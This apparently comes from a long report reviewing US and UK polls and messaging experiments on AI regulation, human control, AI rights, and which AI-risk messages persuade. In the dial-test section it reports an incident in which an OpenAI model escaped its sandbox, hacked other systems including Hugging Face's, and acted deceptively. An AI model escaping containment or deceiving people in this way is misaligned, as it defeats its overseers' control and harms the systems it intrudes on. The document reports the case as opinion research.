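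The Institute for Family Studies has publicly opposed preemption, and its survey of almost 6,200 Americans found that 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) call the survey "definitively unbiased", partly because some respondents complained that it favoured the AI industry. But people who write comments at the end of a survey usually have the strongest feelings, so their complaints are weak evidence that the survey was balanced.

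The most useful questions in that survey described specific harms and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties. Among voters, 70% supported penalties if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 58% if it caused a major error in a legal case, and 43% if it gave a student wrong study help. Support varied with the harm, so voters were evidently not approving every penalty. Support was almost the same if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant (69%) as if it gave instructions to a terrorist (70%), so voters were about as willing to punish a company when its system escaped control as when a human misused it.

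## Surveys on human replacement and the moral status of machines

Most polls on AI policy ask what companies or governments should do. A few ask about the line between humans and machines, such as whether AI should replace people or could ever deserve rights. Large majorities want humans in charge, but they include both people who think a machine could never matter morally and people who think one might someday.

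### The Future of Life Institute's paired statements

On 19 and 20 February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements about AI, and later published the results alongside *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. On the broadest pair, 80% chose "AI should serve people, not replace them" and 10% chose "AI progress should move fast, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems". On a narrower pair, 77% chose "AI must stay under human control" and 11% chose "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter".

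The institute gave results by 2024 vote only for the broadest pair, where 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters wanted AI to serve people. That 16-point gap is substantial, though the institute calls Harris voters' support for oversight "slightly stronger". Because the institute weighted the answers heavily, the poll's stated margin of error is 4.7 points, the same as for a random sample of about 435 people. Even so, chance would explain a gap of only 7 or 8 points.

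Real opponents of strict rules would accept some of the rejected statements. One is that AI should be free to become "a tutor, coach, or companion if users want it", since many people benefit from steady support. Another is that there will be few leading AI companies because the technology takes so much computing power, money and talent. A technology lobbyist could defend either in public. The statement about giving machines more independence from people is less fair. Few opponents of mandatory oversight would volunteer that view, and they would usually argue instead that such oversight is a poor way to keep AI safe.

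The fairer statements got slightly more support, with 15% for AI companions and 16% for the argument about concentration. The difference is small, so one-sided wording probably doesn't explain most of the institute's majorities. But every pair also combines several claims. In the broadest pair, the statement about serving people also includes privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, while the statement about speed includes no specific benefit, such as new medicines. When the AI Policy Institute gave arguments for and against specific rules, support was lower, between 55% and 71%.

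A bigger problem is that none of the statements defends replacing people. The declaration warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, but respondents chose only between regulation and speed, and a voter who wants fast progress may oppose human replacement as much as anyone else. The 80% is therefore better evidence that respondents support regulation than that they are united against machines.

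FLI also showed voters pairs drawn from 33 principles and asked which they supported more. A principle of average popularity would win half of its comparisons. Keeping humanity in control of AI, the most popular of the species-level appeals, won 70%, and protecting children from exploitation by AI companies won 69%. Refusing AI legal personhood won 48%, while prohibiting superintelligence and protecting human relationships from AI each won 43%. Avoiding AI monopolies won 33%.

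### Who wants to slow or ban AI

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to study what kind of person supports restrictions. The survey supplemented the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series, which the nonprofit Sentience Institute has run since 2021.

Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. To measure perceived risk, the researchers averaged the ratings for four statements: that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations. Average agreement was lowest for extinction, at 3.9, and highest for harm to future generations, at 5.1. Support averaged 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 across questions about banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and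 sentient AI (AI that can have feelings or experiences).

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how strongly each attitude predicted support for bans and for slowing AI, controlling for the other attitudes and for traits such as age and politics. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. People whose risk score was one standard deviation (1.6 points) higher scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for bans, or about one point on the seven-point scale. For slowing AI, the difference was 0.49 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points. People who trusted AI were less supportive of both. People who trusted AI companies were also less supportive of slowing AI, but their trust was not clearly related to support for bans after accounting for perceived risk.

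Bullock and colleagues report that people who trust the government to regulate AI are more likely to favour restrictions, but this holds only when they compare people with equal trust in companies and in AI. In the sample as a whole, the correlation between their index of government trust and support for restrictions was close to zero (−0.05 for slowing AI and −0.01 for bans). People who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, and trust in companies and AI is associated with opposition to restrictions. On the one question that asked directly about trust in governments, people with more trust were less keen to slow AI (−0.28). Campaigners for restrictions may therefore find less support than they expect among people who trust the government.

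Political views mattered little. Conservatives were slightly more likely to support bans, mostly because they saw more risk, but they were no more or less likely to support slowing AI. These results are from 2023, before liberals became much more afraid of extinction than conservatives were.

The survey can't show that fear of AI causes support for restrictions. A tendency to agree with a pollster's statements could by itself make people look both fearful and eager for bans. Separate questions about supporting and opposing government regulation to slow AI provide a partial check. If everyone answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8. The actual total is 8.3, so the tendency to agree was small on average, although it may have been strong in some individuals.

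### What people think a machine would deserve

The fifth main AIMS survey, of 1,344 adults in November 2026, found that 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans and 64% thought that sentient AIs should be treated with respect, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). Since the two shares add up to 149%, roughly half the public or more must hold both views.

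Support falls as the commitment becomes more demanding. A majority (51%) supported welfare standards for sentient AIs. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that 37% would include AIs in humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count morally, and that 31% supported legal rights.

| View | 2021 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
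| Sentient AIs should be treated with respect | 75% | 64% | Sentience Institute |
| Sentient AIs should have welfare standards | 59% | 51% | Sentience Institute |
| Sentient machines will be harmful to humans | 69% | 82% | Gault |
| Some AIs are already sentient | 18% | 17% | Sentience Institute |

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI also rose from 58% in 2021 to 66% in 2024, and reached 69% in 2026, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). These figures count people who "somewhat agree" and leave out those with no opinion, which makes support look higher. That may be one reason support is so much higher than in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, where 31% of the public agreed with a ban.

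Support for the ban also varied between survey panels. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit study participants. Of these, 57% supported the ban, compared with 66% in the main survey, a difference as large as the change over the previous three years. The Prolific sample was more liberal, more educated and more familiar with AI, but these traits did not reliably explain the differences in attitudes.

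Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, thinks people are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs "as if they were already here". If so, a campaign that makes people more afraid of AI could also make them care less about how machines are treated. The long-term trend fits this, but in the first two years, from 2021 to 2023, fear of harm and moral concern for AIs both increased, according to the Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. Each survey also questioned a new sample, so the people who became more afraid may not be the ones who became less concerned for AIs.

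Legal personhood is less popular still. In February 2026, 70% of the voters in FLI's poll agreed that AI systems must not have it and that nobody should design them to deserve it. Another 17% were unsure, and 13% disagreed. The 13% may be too high, because some respondents were probably answering carelessly by the later part of the questionnaire, where this question appears. A demand that AI companies describe their systems honestly appears twice in the questionnaire, and strong disagreement with it rose from 1% the first time to 8% when it was repeated 26 questions later. The 9% who strongly disagreed with the personhood statement are about as many as strongly disagreed that people should control their personal data.

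This 13% is well below the 31% who supported legal rights in the AIMS survey, but the questions differ. AIMS respondents were asked to suppose that an AI is sentient, and some rights, such as protection from cruelty, do not amount to personhood.

FLI did not publish the personhood results by party. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the best evidence on ideology, found that right-wing members of the public were somewhat less likely to want legal protection or care for AI with subjective experience. People who used generative AI were more likely to want both. If that pattern lasts, wider use of AI could increase sympathy for machines even as fear of them grows.

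### Is it prejudice to put humans first?

People oppose rights for machines for different reasons, and some do so because they doubt that a machine could ever feel anything. In an essay summarised by *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living bodies and does not arise from computation. McCarthy, in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?*, puts it more bluntly: "You can't be cruel to a toaster". This objection does not depend on favouring humans, so an animal-rights campaigner who thinks every creature that feels pain deserves protection could agree that a computer program deserves none.

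Others oppose legal personhood because of its practical effects. The law treats companies as persons that can own property and face lawsuits, though they feel nothing, and it treats animals that feel pain as property. Someone could therefore want a sentient machine to be treated kindly but still oppose legal personhood for it, so that its makers can't blame the machine for harm it does. Catholic World News reported in October 2026 that Pope Leo XIV had raised a similar concern about human responsibility.

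The hardest disagreement is over whether humans matter more simply because they are human. The philosopher Peter Singer uses the word "speciesism" for discounting a being's interests because of its species, and compares it to racism. On this view, pain is bad because of how it feels, so equal pain matters equally in a child or a pig. The same reasoning would apply to a machine that could suffer. Singer's recent complaint about AI, however, concerns animals. He and a co-author object that language models readily supply recipes for chicken and pork but not for cat or dog.

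In the Discovery Institute's *Peter Singer Decries AI “Speciesism”*, Wesley J. Smith, who chairs the institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, rejects the charge of speciesism as misanthropic. He denies that a rat and a boy have the same moral standing, and adds that making AI behave ethically towards people is hard enough without also programming it with animal-rights ideology.

Defenders of human exceptionalism can also point to newborn babies, who cannot reason or keep promises. If rights depended on such abilities, a clever machine might have a stronger claim to them than a baby. Basing rights on being human avoids that conclusion. Singer's side can reply that babies feel pain, so basing rights on the ability to feel protects them too. They can also reply that people have often used "not one of us" as an excuse to mistreat other humans.

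People can also take a middle position, putting humans first while still thinking that a sentient machine's suffering would matter. Similarly, parents may save their own child from a fire before a neighbour's, but that doesn't entitle them to hurt the neighbour's child for convenience. Many of the Americans who want AI to be both subservient and respected may hold something like this middle position.

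Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, studied what they call "substratism", a prejudice like speciesism but against AIs because they are not biological. In a survey of 300 Americans, it was among the strongest predictors of how much moral consideration people gave to AIs. This is unsurprising, since disregarding machines because of what they are made of is already a way of denying them consideration. Calling it a prejudice also assumes that consciousness does not depend on biology. If Seth is right that only living things can be conscious, what a machine is made of is a good reason to treat it differently.

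Pauketat and Anthis also expected people who think of themselves as citizens of the world to give AIs more moral consideration, because such people tend to extend their moral concern widely. Global citizenship was not among the strongest predictors. Such a link would be a problem for a campaign to unite humanity against machines, since the people most attached to humanity as a whole might also be the most willing to include machines.

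### How long the agreement could last

For now, people who disagree about the moral status of machines can support the same rule. The AIMS question on banning sentient AI drew partly on a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wanted a moratorium because conscious machines might suffer. People who only fear such machines can also support the ban. The personhood clause in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has similarly broad appeal. It opposes designing AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", which suits people who worry about mistreating machines, and it rejects legal personhood for AI, which suits people who think no machine could deserve it.

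Such rules work only until someone builds a machine that many people believe is sentient. After that, even the off switch, which 83% of voters in FLI's poll supported, could divide the coalition, because some members would see switching the machine off as a safety measure and others as killing. In 2024, 17% of the main AIMS sample thought sentient AIs already existed, and another 38% were not sure. Some developers also take the possibility seriously. Anthropic has hired a researcher to work on AI welfare, according to the newsletter *Digital Minds in 2025*.

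Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who "care for and want to coevolve with AI" and people who reject it outright. De Garis predicted a similar divide between Cosmists and Terrans, but he expected it to lead to war. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) were much less certain. Their median estimate was a 37.5% chance that the rights of digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences of their own, would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics. The middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage points.

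## Experiments on which AI risk messages persuade

Polls record existing opinion but don't show what would change minds or get people to act, so researchers have tested messages about AI directly. They have tested the extinction appeal far more than appeals to human control or dignity. Warnings of catastrophe make people think AI is more dangerous, but Americans tend to find messages about jobs and children more compelling.

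### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Since 2023, critics of warnings about extinction have argued that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake videos. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." If the critics were right, an extinction campaign would reduce public support for trade unions and civil-rights groups, which would then have good reason not to join a coalition with it.

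Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

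In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the texts differed in content but not style. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the May and June experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

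| What people rated after reading about catastrophe | Experiment | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Same | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
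| Same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four P values would probably have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. They therefore adjusted the P values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

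The catastrophe headlines raised fear of catastrophe by a modest 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step. Ratings of present harms also rose in six of the seven estimates, though they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right. The February rise was too large to attribute to chance, so reading about catastrophe seems to have made people slightly more worried about present harms as well.

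The exception came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower. The critics had predicted this, and the adjusted P value only just missed the threshold. But the fall did not recur in June, when each group had about 1,200 people instead of 750. The published figures for June imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same change, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

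People in all groups rated existential harm as less likely than present harms, but about equally significant if it happened. This is odd, since the end of humanity would be worse than any number of biased hiring decisions. People may have rated every serious harm near the top of the scale, or they may not have pictured what such a catastrophe would involve. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* concludes that people worry much more about present harms, but this applies to how likely they think the harms are, not how bad.

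The experiments don't rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis. People can call both kinds of harm serious on a rating scale, but the critics argue that attention is limited. A better test would have people divide a fixed budget between preventing biased decisions and preventing a catastrophe. Participants also answered just after reading five headlines, and months of news coverage could have different effects.

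Warnings about extinction could distract governments from present harms even if they don't distract voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. For example, a safety institute might hire specialists in runaway AI rather than in discrimination while the public stayed worried about both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the evidence on policy and public debate and found the distraction hypothesis largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That evidence is weaker than an experiment because interest in everything about AI grew after the release of ChatGPT, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the warnings.

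The experiments are mildly encouraging for coalitions because a group that warns of extinction probably doesn't reduce public sympathy for a partner that campaigns about bias or jobs. But Hoes and Gilardi's article does not report separate effects for the left and the right, so it can't show whether the warnings bring political opponents closer together.

### How eighteen messages ranked

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of the themes of children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They compared the messages on 20 and 21 October 2025, using the MaxDiff method. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments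 for rules on AI.

The 1,063 respondents each saw 15 screens of four messages, which makes 63,780 showings in all. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3,540 showings each. In its simplest form, a MaxDiff score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

If people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.17. If they picked at random, each message would get about 885 picks of each kind and score zero. Scores can range from −1 to +1.

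Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children were also highly effective. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

Because every screen produces one "most" and one "least", the scores of all 18 messages must average zero, so some themes will score below zero. The extinction messages' last place therefore shows that they appealed to people less than the others did, not that they put people off. The test also doesn't show that the jobs messages changed anyone's mind, because nobody measured opinions before and after. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a warning can raise someone's estimate of the danger and still appeal to them less than a message about their daughter's first job.

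Each message was shown so many times that sampling error can explain only small differences between messages. The choice of messages adds more uncertainty, since each theme had only three. Without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," the mental-health theme would have averaged zero instead of below zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic, but three different sentences about extinction might have done better.

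Trippenbach and colleagues also exaggerate in their abstract how uniform the result was. They describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their results it ranks last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues expect child safety to have the widest appeal across parties, and the three messages about it had the most consistent scores.

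None of the six themes was human identity or dignity, so the test provides little evidence about species-level appeals other than extinction. Those appeals may do better. In the Future of Life Institute's paired comparisons, keeping humanity in control was about as popular as protecting children.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. They concede that these come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct evidence that the explanations apply to AI. Some of their own results can serve as a rough test of them.

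Trippenbach and colleagues first point to terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people defend themselves by avoiding the subject or clinging to what they already believe. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would get attention, but most people would dismiss it. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people that they could die, and these scored higher than the extinction messages. News of teenagers' suicides is about death too, and Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with a surge of public interest in AI regulation. The suicides may not count against the theory, because a stranger's suicide doesn't threaten the reader's own life, but weapons of mass destruction do.

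A randomised experiment also counts against the theory that fear leads to avoidance. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an Oxford master's project that divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, one read a hopeful article about efforts to prevent it, one read an article that moved from fear to hope, and the fourth was a control group. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, against 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. They were also more likely to say they would look for more information and talk about the subject.

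People found the frightening article less credible, though. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, perhaps because its readers thought regulation would work better, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. The frightening article most increased support for a six-month pause in AI development, so the best tone may depend on the policy. Johanna urges caution about the results because the project tested many things without firm hypotheses. The project also can't rule out that people would scroll past these articles in everyday life, when no one is paying them to read.

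*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled 89 people at a Harvard event, and their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% beforehand to 56.9% afterward. This doesn't show how other people would respond, because the attendees had chosen to hear about extinction, and 73% had strongly agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. The study also had no comparison group.

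Trippenbach and colleagues' next explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up more than most people find realistic. The bias might explain why they think extinction is unlikely. It is less clear why it wouldn't also weaken warnings about jobs, since mass unemployment from AI depends on rapid progress too. Researchers could test this by teaching some people how doubling works before showing them the messages.

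The last explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives. It fits the success of messages about jobs and children, but not who responded to them. People aged 65 and over, many of them retired, showed the strongest engagement with both. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Respondents may have been thinking of grandchildren, nieces or neighbours, but then "self-reference" would cover anyone a person cares about. A simpler explanation is that people respond to harms they can picture.

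Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this account when they discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they think succeeded in raising public concern. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, though none had lived through a nuclear war between superpowers. On this view, the extinction appeal lacks a familiar example, and a bad enough incident could provide one.

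Disbelief alone could also explain the result. The Argument's poll found that most voters don't expect AI to cause extinction, and people seldom find a warning compelling if they think it is false. To separate disbelief from avoidance, researchers could compare the MaxDiff scores of people who think extinction is likely with those of people who don't. If the first group also ranked the extinction messages last, disbelief could not be the whole explanation.

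In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the most popular theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may therefore sign up for a course instead of writing to Congress.

### The audiences campaigners find easiest to reach

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for people who would be easy to mobilise. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents used sliders to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements. The researchers combined overlapping answers into a smaller set of scales, then used a statistical model to sort people into twenty groups with similar positions. They identified five groups that were worried about AI or expected it to affect their jobs, and were also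 unusually willing to take civic action.

They recommend two of these in particular. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are mostly educated office workers who use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. They are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older and better off, and worry more about society than about themselves. About 60% of them think AI is regulated too little, and 57% worry about AI decisions in warfare.

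World Guardians and Tech-Positive Urbanites may be easy to recruit, but they are a narrow base for a coalition. World Guardians lean socially progressive and worry more than average about climate change, and Tech-Positive Urbanites go to protests much more often than their compatriots. A movement of these two groups could look left-wing to conservatives, and partisan cues could then turn AI safety into one side's issue. The MaxDiff test can't show which messages would work on these groups, because its respondents were different people, all in the United States.

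Trippenbach and colleagues chose their themes in the hope that anger over everyday harms will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, a strategy that does not depend on a shared human identity. After a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, for instance, legislators might require safety tests before release, and the same tests could later detect a model that evades human control. The researchers acknowledge that legislators might instead only set age limits for chatbots.

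### What moved liberals and conservatives in dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they agree or disagree with a message they are hearing, so researchers can see which sentences raise or lower agreement. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The research firm ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

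The script began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes and finally to regulation. In July, it cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Conservatives may distrust technology executives in general, or suspect that people who sell AI have a motive to exaggerate its power. Simple party loyalty is a poor explanation, since Musk had worked for Trump's return to office.

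If the whole country reacted as these groups did, company leaders' warnings in September would have alarmed liberals more than conservatives. That would fit the wide gap between them in YouGov's September poll on extinction, though the poll cannot show that the warnings caused the gap.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophe plausible, and people compared the incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

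This supports the idea that the extinction appeal lacks a familiar example. So does Tabi Ward's larger study of other AI harms, an honours project described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, and the project's advice is to use vivid stories, ideally with identifiable victims.

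However, Engagious changed several things between July and August. The new script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive and would explain some of the talk about films. More news about AI had also come out in the meantime. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have needed to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in whether they mentioned it.

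Engagious also replaced one of its arguments about current problems, "AI is making people dumber." It had done poorly in July because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber, though they worried about children. The August replacement, "AI is dehumanizing," scored much better, and slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. This is the best sign so far that an appeal to dignity can reach both sides. But liberals and conservatives could both rate the argument highly while thinking of different things, such as a chatbot that replaces a friend or an employer that uses software to fire people. The new argument may also have scored better partly because the rest of the script had improved.

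In July, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included a "kill switch", mandatory incident reporting, and testing by the Department of Energy. If that holds more widely, a coalition for regulation doesn't need to convince its members that humanity is in danger.

Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals, including a woman who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

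Focus groups can help explain why people react as they do, but they are poor at measuring how many people would react that way, because participants hear each other's comments and one confident speaker can influence the rest. Engagious's summary gives no group sizes, dial scores or sponsor. If each of the four groups had ten people, the margin of error for a percentage from one round would be about 15 points even with random sampling, and about 22 points for conservatives alone. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI that promised huge gains in health and food production. Participants found it weak, but an industry campaign would probably make a more careful case.

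### Messages about human control and dignity

No published randomised experiment appears to have tested a message about human identity or human control over AI and reported its effects separately by political party. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment included a text on common humanity, but that text concerned cooperation with China and had little measurable effect.

The closest large test is Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, in which 2,911 adults in Britain heard five recorded messages in random order and moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they listened. One message warned of runaway risks and called for AI to stay under human control. Ten seconds in, it averaged 53.9, while the other four averaged between 61 and 63. When people rated the messages afterwards, it scored 70.4 and came fourth.

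| Message | Rating afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Make AI companies ask and pay creators | 75.4 |
| Give an independent regulator power to switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control | 70.4 |
| Lead the world in trusted AI | 67.1 |

People rated the human-control message higher once they had time to think. Among "Alarmed Populists", a group with very high concern about AI and almost no trust in government, its average rating rose from 54 during the recording to 77 afterwards. Among people with no settled view of AI, the rating reached only 63. Everyone heard every message and there was no control group, so the ratings show how persuasive people found the messages, not whether their opinions changed.

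The message also combined human control with distant catastrophe, and the catastrophe may have put people off. In Diffusion's focus groups, one woman called such talk "scaremongering" and another thought people could "pull the plug out and it's gone". Someone who believes that has no reason to fear losing control. But the regulator message, which came second, included the power to switch off unsafe systems, so people may like human control better when it is presented as a specific power than as a warning.

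Diffusion advises naming the people responsible and never presenting AI itself as the actor. Species-level framing does nearly the opposite, since it presents machines as the opponent. Diffusion bases its advice partly on the copyright and workers' messages, which blamed companies and did well. But the five messages also differed in subject, tone and remedy, so the results can't show that blaming companies is why those two did well.

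Diffusion also asked people to choose between supporting technological innovation and reining in billionaires who use AI. One version accused the billionaires of enriching themselves at the expense of jobs and wages, and the other accused them of taking over people's lives and the country. Diffusion says the takeover version did slightly better among the most populist groups, but its figures show the reverse for Alarmed Populists, 91% of whom chose reining in billionaires in the wealth version and 85% in the takeover version. Even the takeover version is about losing control to other humans. Majorities of both Green voters and voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, preferred reining in billionaires to a pro-business alternative, so a human opponent can also unite people who disagree on much else.

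In the United States, Toscano and Stone tested language closer to dignity by showing voters quotations without naming the speakers. The most popular came from Pope Leo XIV, who asked AI developers for moral discernment and "a genuine reverence for life". About 60% of voters agreed with it. 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". The investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI development as a moral obligation divided voters, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Hiding the names removed any partisan cue, but the Pope asked for good conduct without criticizing anyone, so his quotation is easier to accept than Hawley's attack on a "rich and powerful elite". Toscano and Stone published results by party for policies but not for the quotations.

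Campaigners can also use machines as the enemy for partisan purposes. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026, and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example video promises guaranteed jobs and health care, then says of opposing politicians, "They work for the bots. We work for you." Because the video also makes these large economic promises, researchers cannot tell from its overall effect how much the line itself persuades. The line treats political opponents as allies of the machines, whereas the common ingroup model depends on seeing opponents as fellow humans.

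## Experiments on whether machines make people feel united as humans

A message can convince people that AI is dangerous without making them feel any closer to their political opponents. Psychologists have studied whether machines bring people closer together, mainly in experiments about robots. They remind people that machines exist or are taking jobs, then measure how those people regard other groups. Some experiments made people slightly more tolerant, but others made them less helpful or more hostile to immigrants.

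### Six studies of robots and prejudice

Most of the hopeful evidence comes from *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020). The researchers expected reminders of robots to reduce prejudice by increasing panhumanism, a feeling of closeness to all humans whatever their race, religion or country. The common ingroup identity model predicts this effect, while realistic group conflict theory predicts more prejudice as jobs become scarce. The paper reports a total of 3,312 participants, but the samples in its six studies add up to 3,022.

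| Study | People | Reminder of robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | None (a survey) | People more anxious about robots were less prejudiced |
| 2 | 323 | An article on robots taking jobs | Slightly less prejudice |
| 3 | 599 | A robot among the candidates to rate | Outgroups rated 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
| 4 | 729 | Robots in an imaginary community | Black–White bonus gap of $1.29 instead of $4.67 |
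| 5 | 583 | Writing a short essay on robot workers | More panhumanism, no change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | A short text on robots' future roles | More panhumanism, outgroups rated 5.2 points higher |

Study 1 was a survey, and its correlations were weak, between −0.16 and −0.25. The analysis may also have exaggerated them. For their regressions, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from that person's answers, a common way to correct for people who always pick high or low numbers. After this step, someone whose anxiety about robots is above their own average has to be below it on something else, so the subtraction itself produces part of the negative relationship.

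In Study 2, people read one of two news articles. One described robots taking more and more human jobs, and the other called rising automation largely a myth. Out of four groups, readers of the first article named an average of 0.38 that they would refuse to live near, compared with 0.59 for readers of the second. Those who read about robots taking jobs were also a little less anxious about the groups and a little less resentful of immigrants. The differences were about 0.2 standard deviations, with P values of 0.044, 0.048 and 0.09.

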